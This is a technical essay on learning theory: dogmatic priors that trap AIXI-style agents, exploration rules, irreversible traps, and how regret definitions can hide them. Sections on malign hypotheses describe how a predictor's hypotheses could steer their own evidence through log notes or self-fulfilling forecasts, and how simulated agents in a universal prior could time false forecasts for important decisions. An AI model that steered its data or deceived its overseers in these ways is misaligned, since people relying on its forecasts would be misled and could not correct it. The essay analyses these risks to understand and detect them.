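Kosoy's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), studies repeated choices among slot machines, or arms. Each arm has a set of possible outcome distributions, and the theory assumes that an opponent chooses from this set. Kosoy proves upper bounds on regret for an algorithm called IUCB, with a separate bound for cases with a positive gap. Kosoy also proves lower bounds on how regret grows with certain parameters of the problem.

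Worst-case reasoning hurts performance when the world is safer than the hypotheses allow. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports simulations in which one arm may be a trap. In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did about as well as a Bayesian agent with a correct prior, and it matched or outperformed classical agents across the risky settings. In a relatively safe world, its regret was substantially higher than that of the classical agents.

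*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* concludes that the general guarantees for infra-Bayesian agents are "pretty weak", although its author finds it plausible that the theory brings a solution closer. Kosoy's thesis came later, but its bounds for slot machines do not answer this criticism, because there no choice affects which options remain later. The essay also notes that neither classical nor infra-Bayesian theory has a good account of what an agent should do when its environment may contain traps.

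## Checking whether the prior will stop the agent from exploring

If the class contains a true hypothesis, the passive bound holds, but the agent may still never try the best action, depending on the prior weights. In passive prediction, badly chosen weights do fairly little harm. Giving the true hypothesis a thousandth of the weight it should have raises the bound by 6.9 nats. But an agent with badly chosen weights can follow a poor policy forever, and Leike and Hutter proved that a dogmatic prior can have this effect for almost any policy.

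### A prior that enforces a policy

The construction starts from any universal mixture ξ and any computable policy π. Leike and Hutter define an environment ν with two rules:

- While the agent's actions match π, ν gives observations and rewards the same probabilities as ξ does.
- From the first action that departs from π, every reward is 0.

They work with a class slightly larger than the computable environments, which contains the mixture ξ itself and therefore also ν. For a small number ε, the new mixture is

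ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ.

The weights add up to less than one, which the theory allows. Normalized, they are 1/(1 + ε) for ν and ε/(1 + ε) for ξ. By the theorem, if an agent that uses ξ′ has followed π so far, and the value of π under ξ from the current history is still above ε, then the action that π prescribes is the only optimal one for that agent.

While the agent follows π, ν and ξ give the same probability to everything it observes, so Bayes' rule leaves their shares unchanged. With ε = 0.1, the share of ν is 0.91 on the first day and after a million days. If the agent departs from π, its expected value is 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ. Since ξ has a share of 0.091, departing is worth at most 0.091. Staying has the same value under both, which is above 0.1 by assumption. The agent therefore leaves π only if the value of staying later falls to 0.091 or below.

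The passive bound barely reflects this. Every hypothesis in ξ keeps at least one twentieth of its old weight, so the bound rises by at most ln 20, or 3.0 nats. For a hypothesis with an old weight of 2⁻²⁰, it rises from 13.9 nats to at most 16.9.

Suppose the agent guesses bits and receives a reward of 1 for each correct guess. A policy that gets every third bit right earns 1/3 per guess on average, while random guessing earns 1/2. With a dogmatic prior for that policy, AIXI keeps following it and earns less than it would by guessing randomly. An agent that maximizes only its next reward eventually departs from the policy, because it learns to expect almost no reward at the steps where the policy guesses wrong and so gives up almost nothing by departing there. The first reward it receives after departing rules out ν.

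Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior, under which every policy is optimal for an agent with a lifetime of m steps. A universal prior can be defined by feeding random bits to a universal machine as its program. With two actions, 0 and 1, the modified machine treats the first m bits of the program as a key. Wherever the key has a 1, the machine swaps the agent's action before passing it on. All keys are equally likely, so the mixture predicts the same observations and rewards whatever the agent does, and the agent's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. The key also makes every program m bits longer, which raises the passive bound. For m = 1,000 the bound rises by 693 nats, which is what a forecaster would lose by announcing 50 percent for 1,000 binary outcomes that were in fact certain.

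### What remains of AIXI's optimality

A corollary of the theorem is that, for any computable policy π and any tolerance, some universal prior keeps AIXI's value within that tolerance of π's in every environment, computable or not. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.01, AIXI only needs to copy π over the effective horizon of 459 steps. There are finitely many histories of that length, and ξ gives π a positive value after each one, so we can choose an ε below the smallest value.

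Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's measure of intelligence averages a policy's expected reward over all environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI was supposed to score highest on this measure, but it does so only if the agent and the measure use the same prior. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI with a different universal prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and that under some priors a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum.

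AIXI is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy dominates it by doing at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But every policy is Pareto optimal when the class contains all computable environments. Suppose a rival differs from a policy π, and they first choose different actions at some history. A simple environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes π's action and 0 forever if it takes another. The rival does worse than π there, so it doesn't dominate π.

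Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the machines behind these priors are unnatural, so one could object that nobody would choose such priors. They consider requiring that the chosen machine and a reference machine can each simulate the other with a short program, but this only moves the arbitrary choice to the reference machine. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to find a natural machine by asking how likely machines are to simulate one another, but the stationary distribution he needed does not exist.

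### Ordinary priors with the same effect

Economists had found the same problem decades earlier, using priors that include no disasters. *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) studies a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price. Even if she plans optimally over an infinite future, she may settle permanently on the less profitable of two prices.

In a simplified example, a shop earns an average of 50 cents per customer at its usual price. At a new price, each sale would earn a dollar, and the owner thinks it equally likely that 60 percent or 30 percent of customers would buy. She values a dollar of profit from each customer at 0.95 times a dollar from the previous one. At the start, trying the new price on five customers is worth the expected cost.

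Let p be the owner's current weight on the 60 percent hypothesis. Offering the new price to one more customer costs her 0.2 − 0.3p dollars in expectation. Even if that customer's decision revealed which hypothesis is true, the later gain would be worth at most 1.9p dollars. The cost exceeds this gain once p is below 1/11, or about 9 percent, so she should then never offer the new price again. Five refusals in a row reduce p from 50 percent to 6 percent. If 60 percent of customers would buy, the first five all refuse with a probability of 1 percent, so she has at least a 1 percent chance of permanently abandoning the better price. She would then lose 10 cents per customer without discovering her mistake, because sales at the old price give her no evidence about the new one.

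In 1993 Drew Fudenberg and David Levine named the game-theoretic version self-confirming equilibrium. Each player's strategy is a best response to her beliefs, and her beliefs are correct about everything that happens in play, but they may be wrong about what would happen if she acted differently. Suppose a firm would earn 2 million by entering a market peacefully and lose 1 million in a price war. If it believes a price war is more than two-thirds likely, it stays out. The incumbent would share the market, but the firm never learns this because it stays out. In a Nash equilibrium, the firm would have to be right about the incumbent's response, so it would enter. The agents of Meulemans and colleagues, which also predict their own actions, converge to a related equilibrium, in which each policy is approximately a best response to the agent's own beliefs.

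*Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) calculates how likely such failures are when nobody plans ahead. In its model, customers arrive one at a time and choose between two products. Each customer sees all earlier choices and ratings and picks what looks best to her, without experimenting for the benefit of later customers. If customers go by average ratings, the chance that almost all of them choose the worse product is at least proportional to the difference in quality. The total loss then grows in proportion to the number of customers, T, whereas good exploration algorithms keep it to the order of log T. Initial ratings help less than an older argument suggested. That argument gave only a failure probability that shrinks exponentially with the number of initial ratings, and the new result essentially removes the exponential factor.

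The result covers Bayesian customers with independent beliefs about the two products. A separate theorem extends it to correlated beliefs, assuming the true qualities are drawn from the customers' prior, so even a correct prior does not protect myopic learners from exploring too little.

A few optimists help. Banihashem and colleagues consider customers who rate each product at the top of a confidence interval, whose width depends on a parameter η. If a fraction q of customers do this, the loss is at most of order T · e^(−cη) + η/q for some constant c. With a fixed η the first term still grows with T, so the intervals have to widen as log T grows. Pessimism, by contrast, makes failure about as likely as going by average ratings does. Other researchers have found that customers who simply choose what looks best can learn well if their needs are diverse enough, but those results require strong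 assumptions about how needs relate to rewards.

### Three exploration rules

Thompson sampling draws one environment at a time from the posterior and acts on it. Under the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.1, about 91 percent of draws select ν, and the agent then follows π. But the chance of drawing ν 50 times in a row is below 1 percent. Once a different draw has led the agent away from π, receiving a reward rules out ν.

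The rule works because the true environment keeps a positive posterior weight. Every policy that is best in some surviving hypothesis therefore gets tested from time to time, and the survivors end up agreeing with the truth about the policies the agent might adopt. Besides the convergence in value mentioned earlier, *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* proves that regret grows more slowly than the number of steps under two conditions:

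- The environment is recoverable. An agent that followed the worst policy until step t and then switched to the best one must expect almost the same value from then on as if it had followed the best policy throughout, with a difference that vanishes as t grows.
- The discount weights are positive and never increase, and the effective horizon grows more slowly than t.

Neither result gives a rate. Recoverability is also a very strong condition under geometric discounting, because the horizon stays fixed and the agent has to recover faster and faster.

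In Aslanides (2016), *AIXIJS*, simulated agents searched a grid of 100 cells for one that gave a reward 75 percent of the time. Thompson sampling started much more slowly than an approximation of the Bayes-optimal agent, and none of its 50 runs found the cell before step 50. It acts on one hypothesis for several steps, even when doing so is unproductive. It still performed far better than a standard learning algorithm that explores with random actions.

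Inq (short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner), the strongly optimal agent mentioned earlier, explores to learn about its environment. At each step it considers expeditions, which are m-step plans that maximise the expected information gain, measured as the KL divergence from the beliefs after the expedition to those before it. It takes the next action of an expedition with a probability equal to the smaller of 1/(m²(m + 1)) and a constant times the expected gain. It also considers continuing expeditions that could have begun a few steps earlier. When it isn't following an expedition, it takes the Bayes-optimal action.

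Under the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.1, finding out whether ν is true gives about 0.30 nats of information. If a single departure from π would settle this, and no other action is more informative, Inq departs with a probability of about 30 percent with its constant set to 1. An ordinary Bayes-optimal agent with the same beliefs never departs from π.

*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* uses a prior with finite entropy, so its agent, Inq, has only a finite amount of information to gain. Inq's chance of exploring therefore tends to zero, which can happen only if little remains to be learned about any course of action within the horizon. Long expeditions are very rare, however, because Inq follows a ten-step expedition with a chance of at most 1/1,100 at each step. The probability of completing one through these random choices alone is at most about 10⁻³⁰. In simulations,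 Inq performed about as well as Thompson sampling on a 100-cell grid and better on a 400-cell grid. Thompson sampling probably did worse on the larger grid because it often drew hypotheses that placed the reward beyond its planning horizon of six steps, and then moved at random.

An optimistic agent ignores the weights of the surviving hypotheses. *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2012) begins with a finite class of deterministic environments. The agent chooses the environment in which the best policy would obtain the highest value, and follows that policy until an observation contradicts the environment. It then removes every contradicted environment and chooses again. If no observation ever contradicts its choice, the agent receives the value it expected. This is at least as much as the best policy could obtain in the true environment, because the true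 environment was still in the class when the agent chose.

Each contradiction removes at least one environment, which limits how often the agent can fall short of the best attainable value by more than a set tolerance. With values between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.1, this happens on at most 230 steps per environment in the class. That is 23,000 steps for 100 environments and 230 million for a million, whereas the passive bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. *Rationality, Optimism and Guarantees in General Reinforcement Learning* (Sunehag and Hutter, 2015) gives a smaller bound for classes that can be generated by a smaller set of partial rules, or laws. If each of 20 features of the world can follow one of two laws, 40 laws generate about a million environments, and the bound grows with the number of laws instead of the number of environments.

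In random environments, a single observation may not rule anything out. The agent then drops an environment when the history's probability under that environment falls below a fraction z of its highest probability under any environment in the class. With 100 environments and z = 0.0001, the agent's value eventually stays within any chosen distance of the best attainable, with at least 99 percent probability.

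At the reservoir, an optimistic operator tries setting B immediately, because under H2 it gives a reward 90 percent of the time. If H1 is true and z is 0.001, four days in a row without a reward are enough to exclude H2. Over those four days, she loses 0.2 rewards in expectation.

An optimistic agent never tries an action whose best case is worse than another action's worst case, but an agent that explores purely for information might. Under all three rules, the agent will eventually test a feared action if enough depends on it or there is enough to learn, and if ν is true, the agent will lose all its future rewards by doing so.

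### The defence of Bayes-optimal behaviour

An agent that assigns disaster a probability of 91 percent seems right to avoid it. Under its own prior, every departure from π lowers its expected value, so a critic who calls its behaviour a failure must be using different beliefs.

In some cases this defence is clearly right. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* describes a row of slot machines in which arm 1 always pays slightly less than 1. One of n other arms pays 1, but the agent doesn't know which, and the rest pay nothing. If n = 1,000 and arm 1 pays 0.999, the Bayes-optimal agent always plays arm 1, and over 1,000 steps it earns one unit less than it would have by always playing the best arm. Thompson sampling tries about 500 arms before it finds the best one, and loses about 500 units. An agent that explores too little to be asymptotically optimal can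 therefore do better than one that explores enough.

This defence depends on the prior weights, however. Suppose the operator at the reservoir plans for 1,000 days and counts every day equally. If H1 is true, she loses 0.05 rewards by trying B for a day. If H2 is true, B earns her at most 800 more than A in total. When the prior weight of H2 is below about 1 in 16,000, a trial isn't worthwhile even if it would reveal the truth immediately, so a Bayes-optimal operator never tries B. Under a universal prior, this happens if the shortest program for H2 is 14 bits longer than the one for H1, and a change of programming language can easily make that much difference.

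The operator acts correctly if she has studied reservoirs and really believes that H2 is that unlikely. But if the weight comes from the choice of programming language, her prior is no reason to forgo 800 rewards. In passive prediction, the same 14 bits would add at most 9.7 nats to the total error and the data would correct the weight, whereas here she receives no data that could correct it.

Sunehag and Hutter show that an agent must maximise expected value under a single probability distribution if it obeys a set of rationality axioms about accepting and rejecting bets. One axiom requires an agent that accepts a bet to reject the opposite bet. They drop this requirement for agents that can't plan a long series of decisions all at once, since such an agent may learn an outcome only by accepting the bet. Without the requirement, the agent may hold several distributions and accept a bet that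 looks good under at least one of them. This supports permitting optimism, but it doesn't show that a Bayes-optimal agent with a complete plan is irrational.

They also prove that such an agent does well anyway if its prior gives the truth positive weight and, from some time on, the value it expects from its best policy is never below the best value attainable in the true environment. Under a dogmatic prior, the second condition can fail forever. At the reservoir, an operator who never tries B expects about 0.1 per day, while 0.9 is attainable.

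### Finding a self-confirming belief

The following procedure checks for beliefs that the current policy keeps the agent from testing. For example, suppose the agent has the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.1, π has value 0.3, and the best departure from π has value 0.9 according to ξ.

1. List the live hypotheses, including those with little weight. At the reservoir, a hypothesis with a weight of 1 percent was the one that mattered.
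2. Compare their forecasts along the current policy and group those that agree. Near agreement counts too. If two hypotheses differ by 0.001 nats a day, it takes about 6,900 days to change their relative weight by a factor of a thousand. In the example, ν and ξ agree exactly.
3. Within each group, compare the value of the best departure under each hypothesis. Here it is 0 under ν and 0.9 under ξ.
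4. Calculate the weights at which departing would become the better choice. The agent should leave π once the share of ν is below two-thirds, since one third of 0.9 is 0.3. Its share is 0.91, and nothing the agent observes while following π will reduce it. The belief is self-confirming.
5. Find out how large a change in the prior would reverse the decision. The odds in favour of ν are 10 to 1, and they would have to fall to 2 to 1. That is a factor of five, or 2.3 bits of program length.
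6. Ask what supports the weights to within that factor. Records of other agents that took the action, or a test in which a disaster would be harmless, can supply evidence that the policy itself never will. If there is no such evidence and the action could not do permanent damage, use one of the exploration rules.

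## Checking whether a hypothesis can steer the data that tests it

The shop owner who gives up on the new price stops collecting the sales evidence that would correct her, but she does not shape that evidence. A hypothesis can influence the evidence more directly if its weight affects which questions a system asks, which actions it tries or what it records.

In passive prediction, every hypothesis is tested on the same data and loses weight when its predictions depart from the truth. This includes a malign hypothesis, one that predicts well for a time but whose influence on the outputs serves some other end. In an interactive system, such a hypothesis can lose less weight if its influence keeps the system from asking questions that would expose its errors. Suppose it starts with a thousand times the weight of the true hypothesis, and on these questions it assigns 50 percent to outcomes whose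 true probability is 80 percent. Its lead lasts about 36 days if the system asks one such question every day, but almost ten years if the system asks one only every hundred days. A malign hypothesis can even gain weight if its influence brings about events that it alone predicts well.

### A side channel

Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, gives an example of a predictor that outputs both an official forecast and a diagnostic log. People read the log, and every hypothesis can add notes to it. A hypothesis in probability theory is only a rule and cannot write anything, but in an implementation it may be a program that does more than forecast. People pay most attention to the notes from the hypotheses with the most weight.

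A note that made the world easier to forecast would help many hypotheses at once, so the hypothesis that printed it would gain little. It would gain much more if the note led people to do something no other hypothesis predicted. Demski compares this to a gene that makes the air harder for everyone to breathe, but slightly less hard for its carriers. Such a gene can spread although it harms the whole species. Bayes' rule likewise favours hypotheses that predict better than the others, even if the system as a whole forecasts worse.

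For a numerical example, suppose a system forecasts each day whether a delivery to a warehouse will be late. On some days, the staff follow a note in the log and reroute the lorry. Hypothesis G does not account for the notes. Hypothesis M prints them and correctly predicts their effects, but it forecasts ordinary days poorly.

| | Late delivery on an ordinary day | Late delivery on a steered day |
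|---|---|---|
| True chance | 20% | 90% |
| Hypothesis G | 20% | 20% |
| Hypothesis M | 50% | 90% |

On an ordinary day, M loses 0.19 nats to G in expectation. On a steered day it gains 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.8), or 1.15 nats. If a share s of all days are steered, M's expected gain per day is

1.15 · s − 0.19 · (1 − s),

which is zero when s is about 14 percent, or one day in seven. With 5 percent of days steered, M loses a factor of a thousand against G in about 55 days. With 30 percent, it makes up a thousandfold deficit in 33.

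The share of steered days may depend on M's weight. If the staff follow M's notes on a share of days equal to half its weight, M's weight tends to fall toward zero when it is below 29 percent and rise toward 100 percent when it is above. Once M has nearly all the weight, half the days are steered, and the system's forecasts are wrong by 0.19 nats on each unsteered day. If nobody had read the log, G would have forecast every day exactly.

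An auditor can look for this pattern by summing the log score differences separately for days when somebody followed a note and days when nobody did. M's whole lead comes from the days when somebody followed one.

### Adding a hypothesis that models the log

The example violates realizability, because neither G nor M gives the true probabilities on both kinds of day. The on-policy bound therefore doesn't apply. If it did, it would limit the mixture's total error whatever the system did, which would seem to rule this out.

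The mixture now also includes a hypothesis T, which has a prior weight of 0.001 and gives 20 percent on ordinary days and 90 percent on steered days. If each note counts as one of the system's actions, the bound holds even when every note comes from M, and the total expected error is at most 6.9 nats. With 30 percent of days steered, T gains 0.13 nats a day on M and 0.34 on G. Even if M starts with a thousand times T's weight, T overtakes it after about 51 days.

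This works only if the system enters each note in the history before it makes the forecast. T then needs to predict only how the staff react to a note. If the history leaves the notes out, T has to predict which notes the staff will follow. That depends on the current weights of all the hypotheses, so T would have to reproduce the whole mixture, and the class may not contain a hypothesis that does this.

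Even if the class contains T, the bound limits only forecast errors. Another hypothesis could make the same forecasts as T but also print its own notes. Bayes' rule updates weights using only the forecasts, so this hypothesis would keep its weight relative to T forever, whatever its notes led people to do.

### The Predict-O-Matic

A log is not necessary if people act on the forecasts themselves. Demski explored this case in a story about the Predict-O-Matic, a machine that learns to answer questions about the future. The characters argue about what it will do. An intern points out that several forecasts might each come true if announced, a problem that counterfactual scoring addresses. A mathematician replies that the machine only adjusts its answers towards the ones it should have given, so it might never settle on a self-fulfilling forecast. An economist compares the machine's parts to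 traders in a prediction market. A trader who bets on an unlikely event can profit by causing it, so a market on how long public figures will live also gives traders a financial incentive to kill them. Demski did not mean any of the characters to be right, and has said that he is very uncertain himself.

In the story, the predictions can affect the data, so the passive bound fails for a class in which no hypothesis accounts for that effect.

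John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, argued that such a machine would not steer the world by default. Its world model might include an object called the Predict-O-Matic, but it would treat that object like any other, and it could not know its own forecast before making it. In the comments, Evan Hubinger objected that training favours simple models, and that a model is simpler if it uses the same machinery to make predictions and to represent itself. Lukas Finnveden added that if forecasts affect the data used to score them, training will select models that find self-fulfilling forecasts, even if no one intended this. He agreed that this would probably not happen if the machine could not affect its training data and the model was frozen after training.

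Demski's own reply does not assume that the machine is self-aware. Suppose someone often does what the machine predicts and keeps asking it what they will do next. The first forecasts make their behaviour a little more regular. The machine learns the new pattern, especially where its forecasts worked well as suggestions, and the behaviour becomes more regular still. This process leads to self-fulfilling forecasts, even though neither the person nor the machine was searching for them.

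Experiments show that the training method can determine whether a learner exploits such influence. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a test in which a learner predicts two random numbers with mean zero. The best forecast for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other has no variance at the next step. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error now, but reduces total error if it removes more variance than that at the next step.

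Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent passed the test because they did not exploit this opportunity. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst-performing 20 percent with copies of the best. The learners then failed at high rates, although the measure of performance had not changed. In a simulated news service, recommenders trained this way also caused earlier, faster and larger shifts in users' interests.

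The selection step resembles Bayes' rule, which also shifts weight towards whatever has performed well. But each learner in the population had its own copy of the environment, so it could beat its rivals by making its own data easier. Hypotheses in a mixture share their data, so one gains only if the data become relatively harder for the others. Krueger and colleagues tried rotating the learners through the copies, so that one learner's manipulation would benefit another. This worked in the simple tests but not in the simulated news service.

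### When the truth is in the class

Realizability restores the limit on total error, but the errors can still fall at critical moments, as Christiano warned. Commenters on Cole Wyeth's *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) discussed this problem. One proposed a computable mixture over all programs up to a certain length and running time. Its total error relative to any efficient predictor in this class is at most that predictor's complexity in bits. The commenter thought such a bound would rule out programs with goals. Another replied that a program with goals can predict very well on average and so stay far below the limit. It can make false forecasts only when they serve its goals, or make them about options that nobody is likely to choose.

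A hypothesis that uses the first of these strategies loses weight, but perhaps too late. Suppose a malign hypothesis has a thousand times the weight of the true one and makes the same predictions until one day, when it assigns probability zero to an outcome that is certain. The mixture assigns this outcome a probability of about 0.1 percent, so its log loss is 6.9 nats. The malign hypothesis has no weight from then on. A passive forecaster would have made only one bad forecast, but an agent may have acted on that forecast before the malign hypothesis lost its weight.

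A limited number of errors is much more dangerous if a hypothesis can control when they occur. For a true hypothesis with prior weight 2⁻²⁰, the bound allows 20 steps at which the mixture gives probability one half to an outcome that is certain under the truth. If those 20 errors fall at random among 10,000 decisions, the chance that one of them hits a given decision is 0.2 percent. But if a hypothesis's predictions can depend on which decision is being made, it can cause an error at that decision every time.

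A hypothesis is not penalized for false forecasts about actions the agent doesn't take. It may forecast a reward if the agent takes an action, or a disaster if the agent doesn't. Taking the action tests the promised reward but not the threatened disaster. In the discussion of his essay, Wyeth notes that threats may therefore stay credible for longer than promises. A dogmatic prior keeps an agent on a fixed policy through the same kind of untested threat.

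*Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) studies how such a belief survives competition. The agent uses one model at a time and switches only when a rival fits the data better by a set factor. A wrong model can survive against every rival, including the correct one, but only if it can lead the agent into a self-confirming equilibrium and she then stays there with positive probability. For example, investors who are extremely pessimistic about the stock market stay out of it and see nothing that contradicts them, whereas extreme optimists trade and gradually learn what the market is really like. Ba also shows that the agent's prior must already be concentrated near the self-confirming belief, because with a more diffuse prior some rival is certain to displace her model.

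### The dispute over malign priors

A universal mixture contains every program, so it contains programs with goals. Christiano argued that some of these could acquire real influence, and Mark Xu set out this argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020). Some short programs simulate whole universes, in which intelligent beings may evolve. These beings could work out that someone elsewhere uses a universal mixture to make decisions, and that part of their own universe serves as one program's output. They could then control that output, predict accurately for as long as necessary, and change the forecast when an important decision comes up.

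Unlike an honest program, such a program has to switch from good forecasts to bad ones. Xu argues that the switch adds no length, because it results from the beings' own reasoning and nobody has to write it into the program. The beings can also concentrate on the cases they care about. Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the mixture that favours the beings' own universe, and that one decision in a thousand is important enough to influence. Together, these factors amount to 30 to 40 bits of program length. Both are rough guesses about things nobody has observed, and much of the argument depends on them.

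Such an advantage matters little for a passive predictor. If it reduced the truth's relative weight by 40 bits, the bound would rise by only 28 nats. Leike and Hutter note that changing the universal machine changes the number of wrong predictions on a computable sequence only by a constant. One reviewer of Xu's essay concluded that enough data must remove the influence of malign programs, because in the long run no computable method predicts better than the mixture in any computable world. The reviewer added that this guarantee fails for AIXI, whose future data depend on its actions, and for the Predict-O-Matic. On this view, a universal prior is malign only in certain environments, and the problem should disappear once theorists can handle worlds that contain the predictor.

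In a computable environment, the on-policy bound still limits AIXI's forecast errors, but not its losses or its ignorance of actions it hasn't tried. The reviewer's objection therefore misidentifies where AIXI fails. The objection is correct for environments that must compute the mixture's own forecasts, because these are outside the mixture's hypothesis class.

A commenter in the same discussion replied that trouble arises if the system gets no feedback on some important decisions and the prior contains agents that can recognise those decisions. Such agents can keep their weight by behaving well everywhere else. The commenter expected the same problem with a reflective oracle, even though it puts the predictor's world into the class. The bound is consistent with this, because it limits total error in the larger class but still allows a few well-timed errors or false forecasts about untried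 actions. The reviewer accepted that feedback was central, and described it as the ability to tell which decision is right in any class of cases that a malign program could recognise. Developers with that ability could train on those cases beforehand, or correct mistakes afterwards if none of them was catastrophic.

The participants also disagreed about how much weight malign hypotheses would have. Vanessa Kosoy, in another review of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, argues that the danger comes from hypotheses that refer directly to the agent's own observations. A physical theory has to describe the laws of nature and then specify where in the world those observations come from, which can take many bits. A hypothesis about simulators needs fewer bits for this, because simulators who want to influence the agent would put its point of view somewhere easy to specify. Kosoy therefore expects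 the problem to affect any sufficiently powerful agent that has such hypotheses and prefers simple explanations. David Matolcsi likewise argues, in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, that the argument doesn't depend on Solomonoff induction.

Kosoy's remedy is a version of infra-Bayesianism whose hypotheses do not have to specify the agent's place in the world. Malign hypotheses would remain but lose their enormous advantage, and a system could then act only when its confidence passed a threshold. A commenter doubted that this would be enough, because thresholds fail once malign hypotheses hold more than 99.9999999 percent of the weight, so they work only if the true hypothesis is at most about 30 bits longer than the malign ones. Kosoy replied by asking what a malign hypothesis could explain about the laws of physics that the true one could not.

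Wyeth at first rejected Christiano's argument but came to take it more seriously for a similar reason. Solomonoff induction gives low probability to being run on a computer inside the world it predicts, so evidence that it is being run this way could favour strange hypotheses. He still doubts that the attack would work. The simulators' universe must be simple, produce intelligent life fairly quickly, have vast computing power, and contain beings who care about other universes. If several such universes exist, their inhabitants may also have to coordinate. Nor does running a trillion simulations multiply a hypothesis's weight by a trillion, because the program must still specify a particular simulation and moment of intervention.

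*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* adds that moments worth attacking must have short descriptions, and that few moments do. Fewer than 2²⁰ moments, about a million, can be described in less than 20 bits, which is at most 0.1 percent of the first billion steps. Each time such a moment passes without an intervention, the hypothesis that predicted one loses weight. Wyeth therefore expects a predictor to learn eventually that nobody will intervene, but he concedes that the possibility of an intervention could affect its decisions for many years, particularly around important moments.

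## Checking for mistakes that cannot be undone

A badly timed forecast error does the most damage when it leads the agent to take an action it can't undo. Many theorems about learning agents assume that no such action exists. This assumption is often part of the definition of success, where readers can easily miss it.

### Two mirrored environments

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes two environments such that no learner can do well in both. In the first, the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step as long as it keeps taking action a. If it ever takes action b, it moves to a second state and receives 0 forever, whatever it does. The other environment is the same with a and b swapped.

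Suppose a learner takes b at the first step with probability p. It has no data yet, so p is the same in both environments. Over a horizon of T steps, its expected regret is at least p · T in the first environment and (1 − p) · T in the second. These add up to T, so without prior knowledge or help, every learner has an expected regret of at least T/2 in one of the two. If T is 1,000, a learner that tosses a fair coin at the first step loses an expected 500 rewards in each environment. Taking a with probability 0.9 lowers the expected loss to 100 in the first environment and raises it to 900 in the second.

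In Hutter's HeavenHell example, only the first action could be an irreversible mistake, but here the danger remains at every step. In the first environment, an agent that takes b at random on 1 percent of steps collects only about 99 of 1,000 rewards, even if it already knows that a is better. Kosoy points out that algorithms with low-regret guarantees for broad classes of environments explore at random, so they eventually enter every trap they encounter.

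Kosoy defines a trap as a state that forces regret to grow in proportion to the horizon. To tell traps from ordinary setbacks, one can check whether an action lowers the highest attainable value in the limit as the discount factor approaches 1. A detour of 1,000 steps without reward is not a trap, because the loss shrinks to zero in the limit. The detour removes nearly all the value at a discount factor of 0.99, but only 1 percent at 0.99999. An action with a 1 percent chance of ending all reward lowers the limit from 1 to 0.99, so it counts as leading into a trap.

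### Definitions of success that leave traps out

The most common way around the impossibility result is to assume that the agent can always recover from its mistakes. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) describes weak communication as a standard assumption about Markov decision processes. It requires a set of states in which the agent can get from any state to any other, and the agent must eventually leave all other states for good. The best attainable average reward is then the same from every state, so no mistake can lower it.

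Sometimes this assumption appears only as a requirement that some quantity be finite. According to *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, the worst-case regret in a Markov decision process with S states and A actions grows at least in proportion to √(D · S · A · T). D is the diameter, the expected number of steps the agent needs to travel between the two states that are farthest apart. In Kosoy's environments, the agent can never leave the second state, so D is infinite and a regret bound that contains D guarantees nothing.

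Other theorems assume that time is divided into episodes and that the agent returns to its starting state after each one. In an example from *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026), each episode lasts H steps and the agent has to find the one valid action among N. Any other action leads to a "cemetery" state with no reward until the episode ends. Over T episodes, every learner's worst-case regret is at least (H/4) · min(T, N). With 20 actions and 100 steps per episode, this lower bound reaches 500 rewards after 20 episodes and then stops growing. Trying the actions in random order loses 950 rewards on average. Without resets, a random first guess would have a 95 percent chance of leaving the agent without reward forever.

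A theorem can also allow traps but leave the reward lost after entering one out of the regret. Kosoy describes episodic results in which the agent is not reset between episodes. Each episode's regret compares the agent with the best policy from wherever the agent is when the episode begins. An agent can therefore enter a trap and still have low regret by this measure, because in later episodes the best policy starts in the trap too.

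Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, criticise the standard definition of regret in online learning for a similar reason. A learner repeatedly chooses an action, and an adversary determines the loss. Standard regret compares the learner's loss with the loss another action would have incurred at each step, but it holds fixed the adversary's reactions to the learner's actual choices. Suppose the learner begins with action y half the time. If it does, the adversary imposes a loss of 1 at every later step, whatever the learner does next. Otherwise, the adversary imposes no losses. Over 1,000 steps the learner loses about 500 in expectation, yet its standard regret is zero because no later action would have reduced the loss.

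Arora and colleagues propose policy regret, which compares the learner's result with what would have happened if it had played a different sequence from the beginning. Policy regret is about 500 in this example. They also show that a learner could cheat under the standard definition by repeatedly choosing an action that makes every option equally bad in the next round, so that its competitors do no better than it does.

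The table applies these definitions to an agent in Kosoy's first environment. The agent takes b at the first of 1,000 steps and makes no further avoidable mistakes. Each episode lasts ten steps.

| What the agent is measured against | Loss |
|---|---|
| Best policy from the first step | 1,000 |
| Best policy, with a return to the start after every episode | 10 |
| Best policy in each episode, from the agent's own state | 10 |
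| Best action at each step, given the agent's own history | 1 |
| Best attainable value from the agent's position after the first step | 0 |

The last row is the measure behind asymptotic optimality, by which an agent in a trap counts as optimal.

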